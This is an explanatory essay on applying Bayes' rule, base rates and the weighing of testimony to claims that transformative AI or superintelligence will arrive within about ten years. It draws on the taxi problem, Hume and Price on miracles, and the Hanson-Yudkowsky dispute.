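# How forecasters weigh testimony and base rates for extraordinary claims about near-term transformative AI

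## The claim about near-term AI and the rule for updating on evidence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some well-informed people expect it in the near term, meaning within about ten years, and a few say it has already begun to arrive. Nothing in ordinary experience resembles it. A forecaster who hears the claim has to combine the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past, with testimony, which is someone's statement that the claim is true, treated as evidence. Probability theory has an exact rule for combining the two, but most people do it badly when they rely on intuition.

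The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machine intelligence would rapidly outstrip human intelligence. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would be able to build superhuman machines that could improve themselves. *Is This the Singularity?*, a newsletter essay from the autumn of 2026, points out that this deadline passed a few years ago, but asks whether Vinge was only slightly early.

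### The claim in three parts

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the current version with care, and he does so as someone who doubts it. He calls it the "superintelligence perspective" and separates three predictions:

1. Within a few years, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, so that progress speeds itself up. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement.
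2. That process will quickly produce superintelligence: systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, where electricity and the internet took decades. Believers speak of a century of technological progress in ten years, or of economic growth faster than any on record.

Williams observes that each prediction combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone can consistently think that AI will one day do most AI research, but not within a few years. Williams thinks that the best sceptical arguments challenge only the claims about speed and scale.

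The predictions also form a chain, so the probability of the whole is the probability of recursive self-improvement, times the probability of rapid superintelligence given recursive self-improvement, times the probability of rapid transformation given both. Two people who are fairly close on each step can therefore end up far apart on the conclusion. For illustration, someone who gives each step 80% gets 51% for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 12.5%.

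The chain is only one route to transformative AI, though, which helps the believer's case. AI that never took over its own research might still remake the economy within ten years by doing a great deal of other work. So if the chain would finish within the decade, near-term transformative AI must be at least as probable as the chain, and it may be much more probable.

### What transformative AI and AGI mean

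Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky loosely describes it as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He then focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked, traces the comparison with the industrial revolution to an earlier text of his. Forecasters who want something to measure often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as the threshold. That is a very demanding test, since the world economy grows at a few per cent a year.

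A reasonable core meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Musser (2026) notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once used mainly in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by Caporal (2026) in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*.

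Whether AGI is still in the future depends on how the term is defined. On 6 September 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man tied his statement to a definition or a test. In November, the newsletter post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* explicitly defined AGI, in a deliberately narrow way, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as the post concedes, most actual jobs. The post judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" AGI by this standard.

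The word "superintelligence" has the same problem. When Elon Musk announced on 22 November that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, the computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports the exchange. Musk was responding to news of a mathematical proof and LeCun was talking about machines in the physical world, so more evidence about either would not have settled their disagreement.

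Forecast dates for AI can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median year was 2116. The 69-year gap between these estimates is about five times as large as the change in the first estimate since a similar survey a year earlier, when it was 2060.

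Some of the 69-year gap reflects a real difference, since full automation needs employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But a machine that beats people at every task could in principle do every job, and it is hard to believe that adoption alone would take seven decades. Wording must account for some of the gap, and Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

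Their remedy is to separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company; when widely used products contain it; and when its effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. The gaps can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so forecasters should not assume the same delay for AI, but they do have to say which moment they are forecasting.

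### Who makes the claim, and who judges it

Company leaders and their staff make the claim most prominently. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" in a post that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered in November 2026. People in his position see systems before the public does, but they also have money and careers at stake. Williams adds that belief in the superintelligence perspective extends well beyond the companies, to pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records.

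Academic researchers know the methods, and their views reach the public mainly through surveys like the one above. Superforecasters are people selected by tournament organisers for unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Few of them specialise in AI. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine the probabilities given by many volunteers into one. Platforms have to write questions that someone can later settle, so they usually set a narrower and easier target than full AGI. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier.

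Economists tend to ask when AI will change output and employment, while computer scientists tend to ask when a capability will exist. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. It is therefore worth checking that the two groups disagree before counting one's opinion against the other's.

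### Bayes' rule and the taxi problem

Suppose that the forecaster now has a claim with a definition and a deadline. The rule for what to do next goes by the name of Bayes' rule, and it is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Then:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

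The prior odds express how likely the claim was before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds express how likely it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probability of the claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

The standard exercise is a problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in the early 1970s. In the version in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness in the same conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

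The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. The witness says "Blue" 80% of the time when the cab is Blue and 20% of the time when it is Green, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 12 to 17, which is a probability of 12/(12 + 17), or 41%. The cab was more likely Green, even though a fairly good witness said it was Blue.

Counting cases in an imagined thousand such accidents gives the same result. Blue cabs cause 150 of them, and the witness correctly says "Blue" in 120. Green cabs cause the other 850, and he wrongly says "Blue" in 170. He is therefore right in 120 of the 290 cases where he says "Blue", or 41%. He misidentifies both colors at the same rate, but most of his "Blue" reports are wrong because there are many more Green cabs to misidentify.

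Many people answer 80%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) found that 36% of her subjects gave exactly that figure and only about 10% came close to 41%. People who answer 80% are applying the witness's accuracy over all his reports to this one report. He is right 96% of the time when he says "Green", but only 41% of the time when he says "Blue". Bar-Hillel argues that people leave out the base rate because it seems irrelevant to them compared with a witness who saw the actual cab. In an earlier experiment she describes, subjects chose among written arguments about which facts mattered. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, even though the options included the correct argument that the base rate mattered too.

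The error grows as the claim gets rarer. Tversky and Kahneman recount a study in which another team asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The team asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, and almost half answered 95%. If the test never misses a case, the likelihood ratio is 100/5, or 20, which is much stronger evidence than the cab witness's word. But the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the correct answer is about 2%, which 11 of the 60 gave.

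Someone who takes this lesson too far can make the opposite mistake and ignore the witness. A juror who stays at 15% because most cabs are Green ignores testimony that should nearly triple the probability. In experiments that the psychologist Ward Edwards reported in 1968, subjects also gave evidence too little weight. They considered two bags of chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with the proportions reversed. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. With four more reds than blues, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Typical subjects estimated between 70% and 80%.

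Both mistakes have obvious counterparts in arguments about AI. "The people who build it say it is coming, so it probably is" relies on testimony and ignores the base rate. "The world has never changed that fast" is a good reason for a low prior, but it doesn't justify ignoring testimony.

Another result suggests why these arguments keep repeating. Tversky and Kahneman told other subjects that the two companies were about the same size but that Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. The right answer is still 41%, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60% because people now saw a cause behind the base rate, inferring that Green drivers were reckless. People give a base rate more weight when it seems to have a cause. A sceptic who explains why new technologies spread slowly will probably be taken more seriously than one who only counts failed predictions, even where the two facts deserve equal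 weight.

### Calibration

The court could test its witness, and the natural way to test a forecaster is by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A juror who put the chance that the cab was Blue at 80% after every report of "Blue" would be badly calibrated, since only 41% of the cabs reported as Blue are Blue. But calibration is only part of skill. Someone who ignored the witness and said 15% every time would be perfectly calibrated but not much use. A forecaster who said 41% after "Blue" and 4% after "Green" would be just as well calibrated and would tell the court much more. This test is hard to run on forecasts of transformative AI. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have been settled, but most of these were short-range, and no one has a record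 of forecasting transformations of this size.

### From taxis to AI

Karnofsky proposes a way to apply the rule to forecasts about AI. He suggests that people who call a forecast "too wild" usually have in mind some simple way of looking at things that makes it very unlikely. For example, most start-ups do not become the next Google, even when their founders are sure they will. A forecaster can use this simple view as a prior, then ask how the case at hand differs and whether the difference is large enough to outweigh the prior.

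The table applies Bayes' rule to three priors and three strengths of evidence. The first column of results uses the cab witness's likelihood ratio, and the 2% comes from the medical test. The other numbers are again illustrative.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio 4 | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% | 69% | 92% |

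Two people who agree about the strength of the evidence can still finish at 9% and 92% if they started at 0.1% and 10%. Two people who both start at 1% can finish at 4% and 50% if they trust the witnesses differently. In the taxi problem, the experimenters supplied both the prior and the likelihood ratio. For transformative AI within ten years, a forecaster has to estimate both the prior and the likelihood ratio for the evidence from experts, insiders and the machines' own performance.

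## What makes a claim extraordinary

Sceptics often answer predictions of near-term transformative AI with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised it in *Broca's Brain* (1979) when discussing claims such as levitation and alien visitors. Bayes' rule gives the maxim an exact meaning, but people use "extraordinary" for several properties of a claim, not all of which lower its prior probability.

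### From Laplace to Sagan

The idea is much older than Sagan. David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles contains a version of it, and in the 1810s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put it in terms of probability in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the more it needs "strong proofs". People who report an event may be lying or mistaken, and both become more likely the less probable the event is.

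In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi demanded "extraordinary proof" for extraordinary claims. Sean McMahon writes in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas that Sagan probably borrowed the line from Truzzi, since both were founding members of a committee that investigated paranormal claims. Sagan's word, "evidence," is better than "proof" because no observation proves a scientific claim with certainty.

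By Bayes' rule, a claim becomes more likely than not only when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds the odds against the claim. A claim that starts at 1% has odds of 99 to 1 against it, so it needs a ratio above 99 to pass 50% and a ratio of 891 to reach 90%. Weaker evidence still raises the probability as long as its ratio is above 1.

An achievement, however impressive, is strong evidence for near-term transformative AI only if the sceptical view made it very improbable. The strength of the evidence is the believer's probability for the achievement divided by the sceptic's, and this ratio is usually very large only when the sceptic's probability is very small. Suppose a believer gives some achievement a 50% chance of happening by next year and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the ratio is 5. If the believer had been certain of it, the ratio would have been only 10, but if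 the sceptic had given it 0.1%, the ratio would have been 500.

### The charge that the maxim protects orthodoxy

In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which lets people use the word against any idea that goes against majority opinion. One of his examples is a 2007 proposal that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cold period. Sediment from that time contained glass and carbon spherules, extra iridium and signs of widespread fire. Two critics called the proposal an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" would use up science's credibility, but that warning doesn't explain the spherules, whether or not the impact happened.

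Deming, following Hume, defines a claim as extraordinary only if a massive number of observations directly contradict it. The claim that a dropped stone will hover meets this definition. The claim that people could build a heavier-than-air flying machine did not meet it, because the heavy things everyone had seen fall, such as stones, had no wings or engines. For cold fusion, he would count only failed trials with identical apparatus, and would restart the count if an experimenter changed one setting. By this standard, near-term transformative AI isn't extraordinary, since nobody has repeatedly watched the same AI systems fail to transform the world.

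This definition is too lenient toward new ideas. An inventor with a new design for a perpetual-motion machine could also say that nobody has tested that exact machine, but it is still very unlikely to work, because energy has been conserved in every properly tested machine. Evidence from similar cases counts, and it counts for more when the cases are more alike. Deming also weighs evidence by counting observations, so it would take a million and one hovering stones to outweigh a million falling ones. With likelihood ratios, however, one careful measurement can outweigh many careless ones if it would be very hard to get by mistake.

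In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad more simply defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. The maxim then follows directly from Bayes' rule. But anyone who calls a claim extraordinary in this sense still has to show that its prior is low.

### Five properties that people confuse

A claim may be called extraordinary because it is improbable, unprecedented, important if true, unpopular or contrary to well-tested laws. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is about improbability, and the other four properties matter only so far as they bear on how probable the claim is.

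A claim can be improbable even when it has precedents. Google exists, but any particular start-up is very unlikely to match its success. An unprecedented event may still be quite probable if the conditions for it are new. A lack of precedents is strong evidence against a claim only when there have been many similar chances for a precedent to occur.

Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, an entry on a reference website about probability and AI, argues that a claim's importance doesn't lower its prior probability. Carbon dioxide traps heat whether or not the results are disastrous for people. High stakes do make it worth getting better evidence. Someone buying a house in San Francisco might pay a third party to confirm that the seller owns it, even though there is nothing strange about a person owning a house there.

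A claim's popularity should be treated as evidence rather than as part of its prior probability. If scientists would rarely agree on a claim unless it were true, their agreement favours it, but a forecaster who has already included the scientists' opinion in the prior would count it twice by updating on it again. Arbital treats motives to lie in the same way. A stranger who offers to rent out a New York apartment for $2,000 a month may be running a scam, which weakens his word as evidence, but the claim itself is ordinary because plenty of people own apartments in New York. Similarly, AI executives' financial interests are a reason to give their statements less weight, but don't affect the prior probability of transformative AI.

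Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, discusses a case where it is easy to confuse how reliable a speaker is with how probable the claim is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is not an economist, claimed that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Thorstad calls this extraordinary, partly because a non-professional was confidently contradicting a leading central bank, though he grants that governments sometimes get economic policy badly wrong. Yudkowsky's lack of training makes his word weaker evidence, but the claim is improbable because of the size of the loss, which even the economics blogger he relied on thought "seems excessive".

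The best reason to give a claim a very low prior is that it conflicts with well-tested laws. But a claim can sound as though it breaks a law when it follows from familiar facts. McMahon gives the example of Julius Caesar's last breath, which contained about 10²² molecules. The atmosphere holds about 10²² breaths of air, so once those molecules had mixed evenly, each breath anyone took would contain about one of them. This sounds absurd, but a textbook and some arithmetic are enough to establish it.

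### Unsupported detail and broken regularities

Arbital proposes that two things make a claim extraordinary. One is complexity or precise detail that no evidence yet supports, since each added detail gives the claim another way to be false. The other is conflict with deep regularities about causes.

The entry explains "deep" by imagining someone who has to judge global warming before seeing any temperature records. Summers in the fictional country of Freedonia have never averaged above 30°C, and warming would break that pattern. But the pattern results from how much heat the atmosphere traps, and physicists know very precisely how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light. When the two regularities conflict, the one closer to the start of the causal chain should usually get more weight. The claim that adding carbon dioxide warms the planet was therefore ordinary even before anyone checked the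 records. The entry offers these criteria as rules of thumb and does not derive them.

Three cases illustrate these ideas. The lottery case adapts an example from Laplace, who imagined drawing the number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbers.

| | Number 475,813 wins a lottery | A perpetual-motion machine works | Transformative AI arrives within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable beforehand | Yes, one in a million | Yes, extremely | Disputed |
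| Unprecedented | No | Yes | Yes, though the industrial revolution is a partial precedent |
| Important if true | To the ticket holder | Yes | Yes |
| Unpopular | No | Yes | With many experts |
| Contrary to well-tested laws | No | Yes | No |

The maxim holds even for lottery results, because an ordinary newspaper report can be extraordinary evidence. When a newspaper reports that 475,813 won the lottery, people rightly believe it, although the prior probability was one in a million. Suppose that the paper misprints the winning number 1% of the time and that any wrong number is equally likely to appear. If some other number won, the chance that the paper prints 475,813 by mistake is about one in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, and the report raises the probability that 475,813 won to 99%.

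Laplace contrasts the report of a lottery number with the report of a draw from an urn that holds one white ball and 999,999 black ones. If a witness who misreports the colour 1% of the time says the ball was white, the likelihood ratio is only 99, because every mistake about a black ball produces the same false report, "white". The probability that the ball was white is then about 0.01%. The prior and the error rate are the same as in the lottery, but a mistake about the lottery could have produced any of 999,999 wrong numbers. Predictions of imminent transformation resemble the report of a white ball, because people who are wrong about the future often make that same prediction.

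The perpetual-motion machine breaks one of the deepest regularities in physics, and a new arrangement of wheels and magnets barely changes its chances. Transformative AI within ten years breaks no such law, because human brains are physical systems that already do all the mental work in question. The claim does break a shallower pattern, the world economy's growth of only a few per cent a year for two centuries. A believer can compare this pattern to the summers in Freedonia, because growth depends on the supply of labour and ideas and would change if machines supplied both. A sceptic can answer that research tends to get harder as a field matures, and that this regularity is at least as deep. Nobody has measured either regularity as precisely as physicists have measured carbon dioxide, so Arbital's second criterion doesn't settle the question.

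Its first criterion is a bigger problem for believers. "AI will eventually transform the world" is compatible with a huge range of futures, but adding "within ten years" rules out most of them, so the deadline needs its own evidence.

### Why a claim sounds too wild

Low priors often come from the simple views that Karnofsky finds behind the "too wild" reaction. People can keep that reaction even when they can't find a flaw in the argument. His examples include the claim that a start-up will be the next Google and the claim that college will be obsolete in ten years. Someone who makes the second claim has to explain why the next ten years will be different from the hundreds of years in which college was not obsolete.

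Several simple arguments make near-term transformative AI seem unlikely. The economy has never changed so fast. This century is only one of a very large number. People throughout history have believed that their own cause was the most important, and most of them were wrong. Karnofsky reviewed such arguments in 2021 and concluded that none of them justified dismissing careful forecasts. He put the probability of transformative AI at above 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Yet he found the argument from the economy's steady growth reasonable, and said it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. A ten-year forecast made in late 2026 covers almost exactly that period.

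He also warns against scepticism that is too general. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This is a good objection to refusing to look at evidence, but a much weaker one to a low prior, because people can revise a low prior as evidence comes in. Assuming that a start-up will not be the next Google would have misled Google's founders, but they could have changed their minds as they learned more about their own company, and the assumption is excellent advice for nearly everyone else.

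A forecaster's prior for superintelligence depends heavily on the starting assumption, as a recent exchange shows. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, so reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of it within five years. A sceptic replied that the prior for any single decade, out of all the possible ones, is "way less than 1%". In January 2026 the philosopher Richard Chappell answered that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in a decade that already shows extraordinary progress. Chappell's answer is stronger, because spreading the probability evenly over all decades makes sense only if the decades are alike. But a forecaster who raises the prior because of recent progress can't then count the same progress again as new evidence.

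### How much evidence believers owe

Thorstad argues that believers in explosive AI progress have offered far too little support for the "singularity hypothesis", on which self-improving AI gets smarter at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He thinks they need to give "many excellent reasons", and that "a few suggestive considerations" or a demonstration that such growth is physically possible would not be enough. Until they provide those reasons, he thinks people should give the hypothesis a low probability.

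He supports the low prior with four obstacles:

- Ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. It made up the difference with enormous increases in labour and capital.
- A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
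- Hardware runs into limits on energy, money and physics. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential increases in computing power have bought roughly linear improvements in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

Rapid growth can also look unstoppable shortly before it slows. Thorstad describes a well-known 1960 model which implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating as it had. He cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

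The obstacles count most against growth that continues through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten more modest advances, and he distinguishes the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he thinks "merit serious consideration". If AI research became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, the hypothesis would be false, but AI might still transform the world. Progress can also speed up despite falling productivity if AI systems add research effort faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad notes that many arguments for the hypothesis already assume diminishing productivity.

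Some believers reply that their claim is ordinary once people examine its premises. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about the danger from AI rather than about when transformative AI will arrive. It derives disaster from five premises: AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give AI human values, resources are finite, and nobody could stop an AI smarter than people. A commenter objected that every rational believer thinks their conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so by this standard nobody would count their own claim as extraordinary. The objection is right, and needing five premises weakens the argument further. If five independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 59%. At 70% each, it is 17%.

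Arguments from trends do better. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, another forum post, argues that AI progress could level off only if several trends that have held for years slowed dramatically, and that an intelligence explosion would follow even if they slowed by 90%. On this view, the sceptic is the one predicting a break with the past. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) argues that many people have underestimated AI because of "exponential blindness". Its example is a paper arguing that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete would soon stop growing exponentially. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend.

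Nobody can tell from one day's releases where a curve will eventually bend, and the population model of 1960 also fitted its data well. Still, the trends make part of the believer's claim ordinary: AI will keep improving for at least the next year or two. The improbable part is the step from better test scores to a transformed world, and extending the trend in scores is not enough to establish that.

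### Many modest pieces of evidence

Evidence strong enough to support an extraordinary claim can accumulate gradually. The likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence multiply when the pieces are independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probability of the next, either assuming the claim is true or assuming it is false. In Ward Edwards's experiment with bags of chips, each red chip multiplied the odds by only 7/3, but a surplus of ten would have given odds of nearly 4,800 to 1. Similarly, five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each raise a claim's probability from 1% to 71%, because they multiply the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 3⁵, or 243. Evidence against the claim multiplies in the same way, so a piece with a ratio of 1/3 cancels one of the five.

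Many weak reports add up to strong evidence only if they are largely independent. Thorstad criticises the economist Robin Hanson for taking UFO reports seriously as signs of secret groups, from Earth or elsewhere, with amazing devices. Hanson counts over 100,000 sightings since 1940 and guesses that at least a thousand are both dramatic and hard to explain away. If those thousand were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, together they would multiply the odds by more than 10⁴¹, enough to overwhelm almost any prior. Thorstad prefers the usual explanation for ghosts and witches, that people misperceive things and fit them to stories they already know. People who share the same stories will make similar mistakes, so after the first few hundred reports, more add very little. The thousand cases are also the strangest 1% or so of a very large collection, and any collection that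 size will include some baffling mistakes.

The signs of rapid AI progress overlap as well. Investors spend more because test scores are rising, and employees at AI companies are confident partly for the same reason. Suppose the first of five signs has a likelihood ratio of 3, but each of the others, given the ones before it, has a ratio of only 1.5. Together they raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 13%, whereas five independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would raise it to 71%.

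## When a person's word is strong evidence

Some statements are very strong evidence even when nobody checks them. The forum post *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of someone who says "I can juggle". Most people can't juggle, but nearly everyone who hears the claim will believe it, and they will usually be right. If the same person claimed to have levitated, almost nobody would believe it. The reason for this difference matters for AI because much of the case for near-term transformation rests on what well-informed people say.

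### Hume, Price and the lottery

In his 1748 essay, Hume argued that people should trust testimony only as far as experience shows it to be reliable. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*, lists the circumstances Hume thought relevant: whether other testimony contradicts it, the character and number of the witnesses, how they speak, and how unusual the event is. If someone says he saw a dead man return to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this person is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened. His maxim is that no testimony establishes a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous than the fact which it endeavours to establish".

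Whether the maxim is correct depends on what "falsehood" means. It could mean the witness's general rate of error. The philosopher Victor Reppert points out that anyone applying Hume's theory literally would then have to disbelieve the *Arizona Republic* if it reported that Reppert had won the lottery, because the paper makes mistakes more often than he wins lotteries. Bayes' rule instead uses the rate at which the paper would wrongly name him as the winner, which is almost zero.

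Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, raised this objection in 1767, arguing that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events, such as a particular lottery result. Price also helped to create Bayes' rule, which settles the question. Thomas Bayes died before publishing his essay, and Price wrote roughly half of the published version, including all the numerical examples, according to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018). Stigler argues that Price took on this work to refute Hume on miracles, though Price didn't say so openly until 1767.

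Price was right that a low prior is not enough to reject a report, but his lottery example gives little support to reports of miracles. People who are lying or mistaken about miracles often say that someone came back from the dead, so a report of a resurrection is more like the report of a white ball from Laplace's urn.

Hume's approach can also lead careful people to reject something true. John Locke told a story about a king of Siam who heard from the Dutch ambassador that water in Holland sometimes froze hard enough to bear an elephant. The king decided the ambassador was lying. Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly". Both rulers had seen water only in hot places, so they had little evidence about how it behaved in cold ones. They had some reason for a low prior, but less than if the reports had been about ice in their own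 countries.

### A hundred coin tosses

In 2007 a reader of Hanson's blog worked through an example that makes Price's argument exact. Someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and reports the sequence of heads and tails. Each sequence has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Suppose the reporter gets the sequence right half the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the others.

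If the sequence he names really came up, the probability that he would report it is 1/2. If some other sequence came up, the probability that he would name this one is 1/2 divided by 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, since he could have named any of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 wrong sequences. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2¹⁰⁰ − 1. This exactly cancels the odds against the sequence, so his statement raises its probability from about one in 10³⁰ to one in two, even though he is wrong half the time.

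Now suppose he reports 100 heads in a row. This sequence was as probable as any other, but people who make up coin tosses are much more likely to choose it than any other. If one in a thousand of his wrong reports is "all heads", the likelihood ratio is only 1,000, and the probability that the coin landed heads every time is about one in 10²⁷.

The same formula covers both reports:

**likelihood ratio = r / ((1 − r) × q)**

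Here r is the probability that the reporter is right and, when the claim is false, q is the share of his wrong reports that make it. The cab witness was right 80% of the time and could be wrong in only one way, so q was 1 and the ratio was 4. For a report of an ordinary lottery number, q is tiny, so the ratio is enormous.

A precise report deserves more trust than a vague one if the speaker was in a position to observe the details. An engineer who says that a certain system solved a certain problem last Tuesday is unlikely to have made that exact statement if it were false, because she could have made countless other false statements instead. A vague claim like "AI is about to change everything" is much more likely to be made even if it's false, because it's a popular thing to say. Detail doesn't help a prediction in the same way. Adding "in March 2029" makes it less likely that other people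 would say the same thing by mistake, but also makes the prediction less likely to be true.

The figure of one in 10²⁷ depends on the coin being fair. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has two heads, the same report raises the probability of 100 heads to about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the coin is two-headed. Testimony can raise a claim's probability much more when there is a plausible way for the claim to be true. This is why believers in near-term transformative AI need arguments about mechanisms, such as recursive self-improvement, as well as endorsements from impressive people.

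### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In January 2007 Hanson argued that an extraordinary claim is usually itself extraordinary evidence. He wrote that he would be very unlikely to make such a claim unless he had good reasons to think it true. Listeners should be more sceptical than usual only when a person would be fairly likely to make the claim even if it were false.

Another reader gave an example from the morning of 11 September 2001. Half an hour before his doctoral defence, he read an email saying that large aeroplanes had crashed into well-known buildings 50 miles away. He was almost certain at once that it was true. The message appeared to be copied from the Czech Press Agency, its sender didn't usually make up such things, and the agency was even less likely to. The event had been extremely improbable, but a false report of it was even less probable.

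Yudkowsky replied in *Some claims are just too extraordinary* that the prior also matters, and that some priors are too low for anyone's word to overcome. He would not believe someone who said their coffee was disobeying conservation of angular momentum. In the discussion, he granted that people lie about this even less often than they lie about dead relatives, which makes the coffee claim stronger evidence. But he thought its prior was lower by a much larger factor.

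Some invented numbers show how both men can be right. The table assumes that a colleague always mentions the event if it has happened.

| The colleague says | Prior probability | False-report rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My train was late" | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 84% |
| "My house burned down last night" | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 91% |
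| "My coffee is breaking the laws of physics" | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The fire is 50,000 times less probable than the late train, but the colleague is 100,000 times less likely to invent it, so the report of the fire is slightly more credible. This is the pattern Hanson had in mind. Yudkowsky had in mind cases like the coffee story, which the colleague is 100 times less likely to invent than the fire, but which is much less credible because its prior is 100 trillion times lower.

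Hanson answered that blaming the hypothesis was misleading, since the more fundamental problem is that some people are too gullible about some extreme claims. Yudkowsky had a good reply. When studies paid for by an industry reach the conclusions it wants, people suspect that the funding influenced the results, which is a complaint about the false-report rate. When a paper claims that people can predict a light controlled by random thermal noise, readers ask for extraordinary evidence, and they should do so even if the experimenters have nothing to gain.

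Yudkowsky thinks science can overcome lower priors than a person's word can, because replication keeps out many false claims. He might believe the report about the coffee if *Physics Today* published it with at least three replications. But he thinks even this evidence is sometimes too weak, and gives replicated reports of extrasensory perception (ESP) as a possible example.

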